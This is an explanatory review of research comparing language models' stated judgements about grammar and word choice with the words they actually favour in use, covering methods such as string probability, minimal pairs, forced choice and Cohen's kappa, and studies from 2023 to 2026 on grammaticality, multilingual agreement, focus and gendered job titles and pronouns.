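# Whether language models' judgements about words match the words they use

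## Judging a word, using a word, and comparing the two

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to write and to settle questions about writing, such as which of two words is right, whether a sentence sounds odd, or which phrasing reads better. The way these models work does not guarantee that a model's answers will match the words it uses when writing about something else.

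Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether "congressperson" or "congressman" is the better word for a member of the US Congress, and it recommends "congressperson" because that word fits everyone. Later, the user asks for a news paragraph about a vote on a farm bill, with a quotation from a member called Casey, and the chatbot calls Casey a "congressman". The pair of words comes from *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which reports controlled experiments on gendered job titles and pronouns. Whether the model has contradicted itself depends on exactly what the user asked and on how much one paragraph reveals about the words the model usually uses.

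The recommendation is a metalinguistic judgement, meaning an answer to a question about language. The paragraph is ordinary generation, meaning text a model writes for a task that is not about wording. "Congressperson" and "congressman" are variants, words that could fill the same place with the same basic meaning. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses "metalinguistic" more broadly, for any instruction that refers to communication or to the linguistic nature of the output, so "Tell me a joke" counts and "What is the capital of France?" does not. The request for a news paragraph would also count. The narrower sense is more useful here because that request does not direct the model's attention to the choice between the two words.

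### How one word comes out rather than another

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It usually samples, which means drawing a token at random with more probable tokens coming up more often, but it can also pick the most probable token every time.

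Suppose the text so far is "Casey is a", and the token "congress" has a probability of 0.004. After "congress", the token "man" has a probability of 0.6, "woman" 0.3 and "person" 0.05. (Real vocabularies may split these words differently.) Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.0024 for "congressman", 0.0012 for "congresswoman" and 0.0002 for "congressperson". Under plain sampling, "congressman" appears twelve times as often as "congressperson", but "congressperson" still appears sometimes, so a single paragraph containing it is not a sign of inconsistency. If the software always takes the most probable token, the rarer word never appears, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

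A base model is trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences, often through learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer. The familiar chatbots are all post-trained. This further training can change what a model recommends and what it writes, but the two don't necessarily change together.

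Researchers can read the probabilities directly for open-weight models, whose files anyone may download. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly return text without the probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) set up the comparison between prompted judgements and probabilities that much later work has followed. It reports that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, scores open-weight models by the probability of each answer option, but scores closed models by the text they generate because their probabilities are unavailable. The most precise evidence about word choice therefore comes from open-weight models, which are often not the ones people consult about their prose.

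### Four questions that sound like one

The question "Which word is better?" is imprecise. It could mean any of at least four specific questions, and a model's answer to one does not necessarily answer the others.

"Is it correct?" can only be answered against a norm, such as a dictionary, a school grammar or a newspaper's style guide. Guides disagree, but once the user has named one, anybody can look up the answer. "Is it acceptable?" asks what speakers of the language accept. Linguists answer it by asking native speakers to rate sentences, commonly on a seven-point scale, so a model that answers it is in effect estimating the result of a survey. The answer to "Is it good style?" depends on the reader and the purpose. The adjective in the question can also imply values, which is why Watson and colleagues compared requests for "correct" and "natural" language with requests for "inclusive"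 language.

The question "What would you write?" differs because it calls for a prediction about the model itself, and whether the answer is true depends only on what the model writes. If the model predicts that it would write "congressperson" and then writes "congressman" in most paragraphs of that kind, its prediction was wrong.

With the other three questions, a mismatch is a different kind of failing. A person who knows that the house style requires "whom", says so, and then writes "who" has failed to follow a norm they stated correctly. Similarly, a model that calls "congressperson" the correct or better word and then writes "congressman" may have judged correctly but failed to follow its judgement. With acceptability, a mismatch can be no failing at all, since speakers may accept both words, in which case either is fine for the model to write.

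Researchers often ask these questions side by side, and small changes of wording turn one into another. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open-weight models which of two sentences was "grammatically correct", which was "more acceptable", which was "a better English sentence" and which the model was "more likely to produce" (one version adds "as a large language model"). One popular wording is hard to place in either group. Hu and Levy showed models the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" and asked what word was most likely to come next. The question is worded as one about English, but a model's own next-word probabilities are its estimate of what comes next in English text. A model that did the task perfectly would therefore give "is" and "are" exactly the probabilities it gives them when it continues the fragment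 without being asked a question. A mismatch here looks much more like an error than a mismatch over "correct" does.

When a model answers "What would you write?", it is giving a self-report, a statement about its own behaviour. A self-report can be true without privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own states or behaviour that an equally informed outsider would lack. For example, most competent writers of English would predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", both for themselves and for everybody else. Detecting privileged access requires checking whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts a very similar model, which is the test Song and colleagues built.

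### Three measures of use

The other side of the comparison is how the model uses words when nobody asks about them. Studies measure this in three ways. Each captures something different, and studies do not always specify which one a conclusion is based on.

String probability is the probability a model assigns to a whole sequence of words, obtained by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Because the products get tiny, researchers add logarithms instead:

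log P(S) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

Here w₁ to w_N are the tokens of the string S, and the bar means "given". To compare two sentences S1 and S2, they subtract:

direct preference = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

A positive number means that the model assigns S1 a higher probability. This is the direct measure, which compares the probabilities of the strings without asking the model a question. In the invented example above, the difference between "Casey is a congressman" and "Casey is a congressperson" is log 0.0024 − log 0.0002, or about 2.5 in natural logarithms.

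String probability depends on much more than wording. Rare words lower it, and so does every extra token, since each one multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. Dividing by the number of tokens is a common remedy for length. Above all, string probability depends on what the sentence is about. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the pair "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, yet a model could reasonably assign the second a higher probability, because people write about some "he" far more often than about a Cordelia. In their toy test, GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, assigned the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because text tends to mention only one moon.

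The standard solution is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, and Hu and colleagues give an argument for why it works. Let P(m) be the probability that a writer wants to express a message m, and let ε be the small probability that the writer makes a grammatical slip in expressing it. Under their assumptions, the grammatical sentence has log P(S1) ≈ log P(m), and its ungrammatical partner, which contains one slip, has log P(S2) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + a constant. Subtracting one from the other cancels log P(m) and leaves a difference that depends on the slip, which is what the researcher wants to measure. If the pair is badly matched, the two messages have different probabilities that don't cancel, so the result also includes the difference between them.

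Neither "congressman" nor "congressperson" is a slip, so this pair has no ε. The subtraction measures the model's preference for one form over the other, plus any difference in meaning between them. The meanings do differ, because "congressman" normally implies a man. A model might favour "congressman" partly because its training text mentions more men in Congress, and string probability alone cannot separate that from a preference for the word.

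The second measure looks at a single fixed slot, such as the gap in "Casey is a ___", and computes how the probability divides among a list of variants. Watson and colleagues use

share of a variant = p(variant) ÷ sum of p over all the variants listed

which gives "congressperson" 0.0002 ÷ 0.0038, or about 5%, in the invented example. When the gap comes in the middle of a sentence, as in "Hayden left ___ computer on", the words after it matter too. For models that read only from left to right, Watson and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the completed sentence, once for each variant, and take the share of that. The slot measure is then string probability again, rescaled so that the options add up to one.

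The rescaling is convenient, but it discards information. In the example, the three listed words together hold less than half a percent of the probability after "Casey is a". The share leaves out the rest, so it cannot show whether a model writing a real news item would mostly avoid all three words by putting "Rep." before the name or using "lawmaker". The sentence also comes from the researcher, and the model might hardly ever produce it.

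Some experiments use the word a model writes in a gap in a text, rather than its probabilities, so they can include closed models. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, by marking the gap with XXXX. In one task, the prompt also named the two words allowed there. The paper classes this as speaking rather than judging, which is reasonable because the model has to produce the word. But naming the options in the prompt makes the task somewhat more like a question about words.

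The third measure is to let the model write freely many times and count how often it uses the word. Of the three measures, this comes closest to what a user sees, and it is the only one that directly tests a complaint like "the chatbot told me one thing and wrote another". However, the word may not appear, and the count depends on the prompts and sampling settings. Researchers also have to decide which uses to count, since "congressman" may refer to a particular man, in which case the word choice reflects fact as much as preference.

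Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, used pronouns to measure how far slot probabilities and free writing diverge. A typical item begins "Jaime is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film", so the right pronoun is "they". In the free-writing version, the model continues the text. In the slot version, the researchers blank out the pronoun in a sentence and compare the model's probabilities for "he", "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe". They converted three existing data sets so that each could be scored both ways, and tested six open-weight models. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances, and on 24.2% of those where the right pronoun was "xe".

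Neither method can simply be treated as the correct measure of use. The automatic scoring of free text took the first pronoun in each continuation, which sometimes refers to somebody else. It also had no category for continuations that avoided pronouns or commented on them, and people found both kinds when they read 2,400 of the continuations. Still, the two methods are both meant to capture use, and they disagreed on one instance in five, so a gap between a model's judgements and its string probabilities does not by itself show that its judgements differ from its writing.

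### Turning an answer into a number

To compare judgement with use item by item, researchers need a number for the judgement as well. The usual device is a forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of the options shown. The prompt lists S1 and S2 as options 1 and 2 and asks for "1" or "2", and the experimenter reads off the probabilities of those two answers. Models can lean towards an option because of where it stands in the list, so Song and colleagues ask twice. In prompt p₁ the sentence S1 comes first; in p₂ it comes second. Then:

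judged preference = ½ [ (log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)) ]

Suppose a model favours S1 by 0.5 but also favours whichever option is listed first by 1.0. The first bracket is then 1.5 and the second is −0.5. Averaging them cancels the preference for the first position and leaves 0.5, the preference for S1. If the experimenter had asked only once, with S2 listed first, the model would have appeared to prefer S2.

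The sign of each preference shows which option the model favours. The sizes of the two preferences are not on a common scale, because one compares whole sentences and the other compares the digits "1" and "2". A judged preference of 2 and a direct preference of 2 are therefore not necessarily equally strong. Researchers can check whether the signs match, or whether the two measures correlate, meaning that items with a large value on one tend to have a large value on the other.

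Forced choice has drawbacks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) showed that multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks can often be answered without seeing the question, and that several models changed rank once they had to answer freely. Similarly, a question that offers only "congressperson" and "congressman" excludes an answer a human editor might well give, which is to write "Rep. Casey" instead. The alternative is to ask about each sentence separately ("Is the following sentence acceptable in English?") and subtract one result from the other. Song and colleagues used both types of prompt.

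### Why accuracy is not consistency

Consistency is how often a model's judgements and its direct measures pick the same option, whether or not that option is right. Accuracy alone doesn't determine it. If the judgements are right 90% of the time and the probabilities favour the right sentence 90% of the time, the two can still disagree on up to 20% of items, because their errors may fall on different items.

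Language models' judgements about words mostly match the words they use, but this agreement means less than it seems to. Suppose one method tests a model's judgements and another tests its use, both on the same 400 minimal pairs. Each method picks the grammatical sentence in 360 pairs and misses it in 40, and 13 of the misses fall on the same pairs. The two methods then agree on 346 pairs, but they would agree on about 328 even if their misses were unrelated.

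| | Direct measure right | Direct measure wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement right | 333 | 27 | 360 |
| Judgement wrong | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The methods agree on 333 + 13 = 346 pairs, or 86.5%. But two methods with no connection at all would agree nearly as often, merely because both are usually right. They would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that could have remained:

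kappa = (0.865 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.25

A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so 86.5% agreement is only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Counting shared errors gives the same result. By chance alone, the two methods would share 4 of their 40 misses (a tenth of a tenth of 400). If both drew on a single body of knowledge and nothing else interfered, they would share all 40. They share 13, which is 9 more than chance out of a possible 36. A kappa this low is realistic, since Song and colleagues found values of around 0.25 in their grammar experiment, in models that scored well both ways. They didn't use raw agreement because it risked overstating consistency.

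Sieker and Zarrieß compare the two roles with a different statistic, which measures how much a correct judgement raises the probability of correct use. In the table, the direct measure is right in 333 of the 360 pairs the model judged correctly (92.5%) and in 27 of the 40 it misjudged (67.5%), a difference of 25 percentage points. This difference matches kappa here only because both methods err equally often.

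Kappa depends on how the researcher labels the answers. The chance figure of 82% assumes that each answer is labelled "picked the grammatical sentence" or "picked the other one". If the researcher instead labels them "picked the sentence listed first" or "second", and shuffles the order at random, each method will pick "first" about half the time. Chance agreement then falls to 50%, and the same 346 agreements give a kappa of 0.73. Song and colleagues always use S1 for the grammatical sentence, so their version of kappa is the stricter one.

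Neither "congressperson" nor "congressman" is the right answer, so only consistency can be measured, not accuracy. Here kappa can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a model recommends the gender-neutral word for all 50 job titles on a list and favours it in use for 45 of them. Raw agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is also 90%, because a judge that always gives the same answer will match usage exactly as often as usage favours that answer. Kappa is therefore zero. In a case like this, the two rates, 50 out of 50 when asked and 45 out of 50 in use, are more informative than any single coefficient.

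## Grammatical acceptability: what models say and what they find probable

Researchers first compared models' judgements with their use of language in the area of grammar, which remains the best-studied case. Most test sentences have an agreed right answer, so researchers can check a model's judgements and its probabilities against the same answers, as well as against each other. The studies below all measure use by the probability a model assigns to a string, not by counting grammatical errors in text it wrote freely.

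### The first comparison

Linguists had started to ask models such as ChatGPT which sentences were well formed, and to draw large conclusions from the answers. Hu and Levy objected to this method because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model's probabilities favour the wrong sentence, or favour the right one but the model still answers wrongly.

They set four tasks, each further than the last from predicting the next word. In the first, the model supplied the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large". In the second, it chose the more likely of two words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"). The other two tasks used 735 minimal pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one, the model saw each sentence separately and answered yes or no to whether it was "a good sentence of English".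 In the other, it saw both sentences and had to choose between them.

Every task had a direct version and three prompted versions. The prompts differed in how far the sentence was from the point where the model had to answer. For word prediction, the nearest prompt requested the most likely next word and ended with the unfinished sentence, so the model only had to continue it. The most distant prompt began with the sentence, then requested the best next word and ended with "Answer:". An instruction addressed to "a helpful writing assistant" fell in between.

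The six models were three sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 generation. The direct measure was nearly always the most accurate. Showing both sentences side by side made the judgements more accurate for every model that scored above chance.

To measure consistency, Hu and Levy calculated the difference in log probability between the right and wrong options for each item, once from the direct measure and once from each prompt, and correlated the two sets of numbers. (Word prediction has no wrong option, so there they used the probability of the right word.) The correlation weakened as the task moved away from word prediction and as the prompt moved away from the direct version. A model's answers are therefore close to its own probabilities when the question almost repeats the prediction task, but much further from them when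 the question is "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and the answer is "1" or "2".

The ordering is loose, as Hu and Levy acknowledge, and the models are old. One of the accuracy comparisons was also uneven. On single sentences, the direct measure only had to rank the grammatical sentence above its partner, whereas the model being asked for a judgement had to answer "Yes" to the one and "No" to the other, which is harder. A small trial in Mandarin also gave the opposite result, with one GPT-3.5 model scoring about 0.6 by probability and 0.8 when asked to choose between two sentences. Hu and Levy tentatively suggested that a bare Chinese sentence gave a model built mainly for English too little context, and that the Chinese prompt supplied more. This result seemed odd in 2023, but less so after the 2026 results described below.

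### The quarrel over eighty sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, took the approach that Hu and Levy had warned about. They tested eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked three OpenAI models about every sentence ten times: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Only 57.2% of the 2,400 answers were right. The models answered yes 74.7% of the time, and text-davinci-003 did so 89.1% of the time. That model accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and more than four-fifths of the ungrammatical ones.

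The answers were also inconsistent, with an average of nearly two of the ten answers to a sentence differing from the majority. Eighty English speakers who judged the same sentences did far better. Dentella and colleagues concluded that nothing yet justified treating these models as theories of human language.

The models' inconsistent answers are weaker evidence than their low accuracy. Dentella and colleagues used the models' default settings, which evidently sampled, since identical prompts drew different answers. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 will answer "no" about twice in ten tries, even though its probabilities haven't changed. This variation suggests that the model is uncertain about the sentence, which is a fair criticism, but it doesn't suggest that the model lacks stable probabilities.

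In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the same sentences with a new one to make a minimal pair, then used the direct measure. This time the models scored at or near 100% on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, in which clauses nest inside one another ("The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired…"). People did no better than chance on it either, scoring 47.1%.

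The models' probabilities also correlated with human judgements. Surprisal is negative log probability, so less probable sentences have higher surprisal. The higher a sentence's surprisal relative to its partner's, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Some of the answer key was also doubtful. It classed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences as ungrammatical, but people judged them grammatical 43% of the time.

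Hu and colleagues then repeated the judgement task with the instructions given to the human participants, who had to answer "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if it was not. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original experiment had not included, beat the human participants when scored against the original answer key. But both davinci models still judged at close to chance, even though they had scored near the ceiling by probability on closely matched material. This is about as wide a gap between judgement and use as anyone has reported for grammar.

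Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argued that Hu and colleagues held people and models to different standards, because people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank two. More than half of the sentences in the new test were also new. Leivada and colleagues therefore looked for the surprisal cut-off that best separated individual grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as when those models were asked for judgements.

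They also found that Hu and colleagues had coded the answer "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C". This is embarrassing, but they give only one example and no count, so their reply doesn't establish how far the scores would fall under stricter coding.

### Does either side's premise hold?

Dentella and colleagues assume that anything that has learned a rule of grammar will always judge sentences correctly by it. This is mostly true of adult native speakers but not of models, as Hu and colleagues show with a thought experiment in their 2025 paper on string probability. If a model's training text had never contained the word "grammatical", the model would have the same command of agreement and word order, but it couldn't answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. A failed judgement is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the grammar. It is still good evidence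 that the model gives unreliable advice on grammar, which is what matters to someone unsure about a sentence.

A bias towards answering "Yes" can hide knowledge in much the same way. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 after a grammatical sentence and 0.80 after its ungrammatical counterpart. It will usually accept both, but comparing the two probabilities would still identify the grammatical sentence.

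Probability can carry information about grammar even if no cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, contrary to what the reply assumes. As the previous section explained, the probability of a string depends both on how likely its message is and on whether the writer slipped. In an invented test, the log probabilities of the messages are spread evenly between −80 and −20, and a slip always lowers the log probability by 12. The grammatical sentences then lie between −80 and −20, and the ungrammatical ones between −92 and −32. The grammatical sentence in each pair is always more probable, but no cut-off classifies more than 60% of the single sentences correctly. A cut-off of −56, for example, gets 60% of each kind right. A model with flawless grammar could thus produce the same figure that Leivada and colleagues held against text-davinci-002.

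The framework in the 2025 paper predicts this overlap. It also predicts that the two log probabilities in a pair will rise and fall together, because the shared message affects both, and that differences in probability within pairs will correlate with differences in human ratings. Hu and colleagues confirmed all three predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

Their own method has a limit, however, because a low probability does not specifically indicate bad grammar. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) showed this with eight open-weight models in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and altered the ending of each in several ways. "Water cold" breaks a rule of word order, "cold tears" is grammatical but odd, and "cold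 laptops" is grammatical nonsense. Endings like "water cold" raised surprisal less than endings like "cold laptops", and about as much as endings like "cold tears".

This limits the minimal-pair method but doesn't refute it, because "cold water" and "cold laptops" convey different messages and so were never a minimal pair. We can attribute a difference in probability to grammar only if we already know that the two sentences differ in nothing else. String probability therefore can't replace a judge when a user pastes in one sentence and asks whether it is correct.

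A model may still represent whether a single sentence is grammatical, even when a cut-off on string probability misclassifies the sentence and the model's yes-or-no answer is wrong. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence. The probe outperformed string probability both on minimal pairs and on sentences without a partner, and a probe trained on English also worked on other languages.

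The complaint about double standards was right in one respect. Judging single sentences and comparing sentences within a pair are different tests, and comparing their results puts the judgements at a disadvantage. A fairer approach is to compare the difference in string probability with a forced choice between the same two sentences. Two studies from 2026 did this with much newer models.

### One hundred and one languages

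Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested open-weight models from six families on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. The pairs cover only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. Besides taking the direct measure, Chen and Jumelet asked each model in English which sentence was grammatically correct in the language concerned, and had it reply "1" or "2". They switched off extended reasoning in the models that had it.

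The table gives the percentage of pairs that the largest model in each family got right, with every language weighted equally. The last column is the post-trained model's direct accuracy minus its judgement accuracy, which Chen and Jumelet call the inarticulate gap.

| Model | Base, direct | Base, judgement | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, judgement | Inarticulate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
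| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 |
| Average | 81.9 | 70.1 | 78.3 | 69.6 | 8.7 |

(The number and "B" after a model's name give its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

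The name reflects the idea that a model with a positive gap has grammatical knowledge it can't express in its answers. That is a reasonable reading of Llama 3, whose probabilities favour the right sentence in 79% of pairs while its answers barely beat chance. But the size of the gap partly reflects how Chen and Jumelet asked. They showed the model each pair in only one order, balancing the orders across the whole test, so a model that always answers "1" scores 50%, whatever its probabilities for the sentences. Asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Song and colleagues did, would cancel some of this preference for one answer and might well shrink the larger gaps.

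The gap already exists in base models, where it is larger on average than in post-trained models (11.8 points against 8.7). Languages with a large gap before post-training tend to have a large one afterwards. The gap narrows mainly because direct accuracy falls by 3.5 points, while judgement accuracy hardly changes.

Chen and Jumelet call this loss of direct accuracy the linguistic alignment tax. It explains the odd row in the table, where Gemma 4's judgements overtook its probabilities in accuracy. Its direct accuracy fell by 9.5 points, while its judgement accuracy fell by two.

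They traced this drop item by item. Counting every pair equally, Gemma 4 switched from favouring the right sentence to favouring the wrong one in 14.5% of pairs after post-training, and from wrong to right in only 2.9%. The base model had tended to favour the right sentence by a smaller margin in the pairs that post-training turned from right to wrong. In one of these pairs, the post-trained model gives "Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the same sentence with "remain".

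Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text but post-trained models inside a chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. The drop in score after post-training therefore combines the effect of further training with the effect of a new setting, in which an isolated sentence appears as if it were part of a chat. This drop is not good evidence that the chatbot writes "many details remains". Adding an introductory line in English that named the language of the sentence raised the post-trained Gemma 4's score from 76.1% to 79.8%. The same line raised the base model's score by 2.6 points, so a missing cue about the language explains little of the drop. The template itself may still be a cause.

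Averages over 101 languages are also a poor guide to English. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the post-trained models in the table averaged 94.5% on the direct measure. In the 36 with the least, they averaged 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so there was little hidden knowledge for a gap to reveal. The gap also shrank with model size in the Gemma 3 family, from 22.8 points in the 1B model to 3.8 in the 27B one across the seven languages with the most text. When a large recent model is asked to choose between two English sentences, the gap is much smaller than the average suggests.

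### Sentences a model would rarely write

Gemma 4 reversed the usual order in a second study, and this reversal has an explanation. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested focus, the use of stress to show which part of a sentence matters. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Both sentences are grammatical, so these pairs test whether a sentence is true or fitting in its context more than whether it is good English.

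Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs by hand and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He ran them on 17 post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He tested each model with the direct measure, two versions of a forced choice (asked in both orders) and two versions of a yes-or-no question.

String probability beat chance in every model, and in the small models it beat both kinds of question. Forced choice improved with model size. It significantly outperformed string probability in five combinations of model and prompt. Four of those involved Gemma 4 models of 12B and above, where the margins were wide. The highest score, 95.3%, came from forced choice with Gemma 4 31B.

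Pasternak's explanation is that chatbots seldom put a word in bold or capitals without a reason in the preceding text, and his contexts contained no such marking. The direct measure is the probability that the model would write the marked sentence, which is low and erratic when the marking is unprompted. In a forced choice, both sentences are part of the prompt, so the model's likelihood of writing them no longer matters. Including both also makes it clear what the question is about.

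Both sentences in a pair carry a mark. If the mark lowered the log probability by a fixed amount, that amount would cancel in the subtraction, just as the message does in a minimal pair. The explanation works only if the reduction varies with the word that carries the mark, for reasons unrelated to the context.

His second experiment tested a prediction of this account. If unfamiliar marking hurts string probability, then stranger marking should hurt it more, and should hurt forced choice less. Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold with ten random strings of punctuation, so that a model might see "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". String probability still beat chance in all 17 models, which suggests that what they have learned about focus isn't tied to a few familiar kinds of formatting. But it lost more accuracy than forced choice did, and forced choice won significantly in twelve of 34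 combinations, up from five. The difference in lost accuracy remained when Pasternak controlled for each method's accuracy in the first experiment, where string probability had often scored higher and so had more accuracy to lose.

Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was near chance with the random marks, even though the sentence was part of the prompt there too. A general bias towards yes can't explain this, because Pasternak scored the questions by comparing the answers within each pair, which cancels any such bias. Presenting the two sentences together seems to help a lot, unless the wording of his yes-or-no prompts caused the poor results, which he acknowledges is possible.

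His account may also explain part of Chen and Jumelet's result, since a chatbot would also rarely write a stray sentence inside a chat template. Nobody has tested this directly. Pasternak didn't test any base models, so we can't tell from his data whether Gemma 4's string probabilities were better on focus before post-training, as they were on agreement.

### Which measure is more accurate, and what that leaves open

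For base models and small post-trained ones, string probability is a more accurate measure of grammar than the model's stated judgements, often by a wide margin. In large, recent post-trained models, a forced choice between sentences is nearly as accurate as probability and sometimes more accurate, most clearly when the test sentences are unlike anything the model would write. Yes-or-no questions about single sentences are usually the least accurate of the three methods, though they are the form in which people tend to ask. In languages with little text on the web, neither probabilities nor judgements deserve much confidence.

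These results don't show how often judgement and probability agree. The post-trained Gemma 4's two accuracies on Chen and Jumelet's pairs, 76.1% and 82.3%, are compatible with any rate of agreement from 58% to 94%, depending on how many of the errors fall on the same pairs. Hu and Levy's correlations do measure consistency, but only in models from 2022 and earlier. Song and colleagues checked newer models item by item and found the low kappas mentioned in the previous section.

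## Choosing between variants that are all grammatical

"Colour" and "color" are both good English, as are "congressperson" and "congressman", so neither choice in each pair is wrong. A model that calls one variant better is expressing a value, often one that implies a judgement of the people who use the other. Linguists call such beliefs about language, and by extension about its speakers, language ideologies. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, discusses perhaps the most common one, standard-language ideology, which holds that one variety of a language is inherently more correct than the others. A model can reproduce an ideology without having beliefs of its own, because the text it learned from contains many ideologies that people have expressed.

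### Gendered job titles and singular "they"

Watson and colleagues tested whether models' preferences between variants stay the same when the question changes. They used three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations, three sizes of Flan-T5, and three small Llama base models. All nine are now long superseded, and the newest is Llama 3.1 8B. The test items were 52 sets of job titles, each with a neutral, a feminine and a masculine form, and 40 sentences with a gap for a pronoun, each combined with 20 gender-neutral, ten feminine and ten masculine names. The researchers tested the GPT models on only 12 of the job-title sets, because OpenAI withdrew the token probabilities before they could run the rest.

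Throughout, they measured the neutral variant's share of probability, not how often it appeared in free text.

Watson and colleagues first examined what "correct" language amounts to in practice. Every prompt set a goal and then asked for "the best word to complete the sentence". Seven of the goals named a quality that sounds apolitical: correct, accurate, linguistically valid, grammatical, standard, articulate or natural. Others told the model to sound progressive, liberal or conservative, or gave it a stance associated with one side, such as avoiding misgendering anyone or keeping to traditional values. They then compared the share of neutral variants under the seven qualities with the share under each political prompt, to see which political prompts came closer.

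With pronouns, the seven qualities produced results closer to "conservative" than to "progressive". With job titles, the comparison with political labels was mixed. When Watson and colleagues used stances instead of labels, the results were closer to the conservative side in almost every case, for both job titles and pronouns. They conclude that the models' idea of correctness has a conservative bias.

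That conclusion goes a little too far, because closeness depends on how extreme the two political prompts are. In text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, the progressive stances produced a neutral pronoun share 81 percentage points above the conservative ones. With that gap, a share of 30% or 40% would still count as conservative, and so would the model's ordinary behaviour with no opening line. The result does show that a user who requests "correct" English shouldn't expect inclusive English. But showing that the word "correct" pushes a model towards conservative usage would have required a comparison with a prompt that set no goal. In the Llama models, however, the "progressive" and "conservative" shares for job titles were only two to five points apart, so it matters less which one "correct" was closer to.

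### Does asking about a word change the choice?

In the second experiment, the researchers varied how explicitly they drew attention to wording. In the direct version, they compared the model's probabilities for "Hayden left their computer on" and the same sentence with "her" or "his". In four indirect versions, they asked the model which pronoun was "most likely" or "best", either "to complete the sentence" or "to refer to Hayden".

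Watson and colleagues combined these five versions with four openings: a blank one, one that mentioned the choice ("You are choosing between…"), one that gave information about the person ("Note that Hayden uses they/them pronouns"), and one that requested gender-inclusive language. They predicted that the neutral share would rise as the prompt drew more attention to wording, and report that it mostly did in the GPT and Llama models.

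They give the results as regression coefficients, which need converting to show how big the shifts were. For Llama 3.1 8B and job titles, the baseline is −0.96 and the effect of naming the alternatives is +0.74. If these are on the logit scale, the logarithm of a share divided by one minus that share, then

baseline share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.96) ≈ 28%

share with alternatives named = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.22) ≈ 45%

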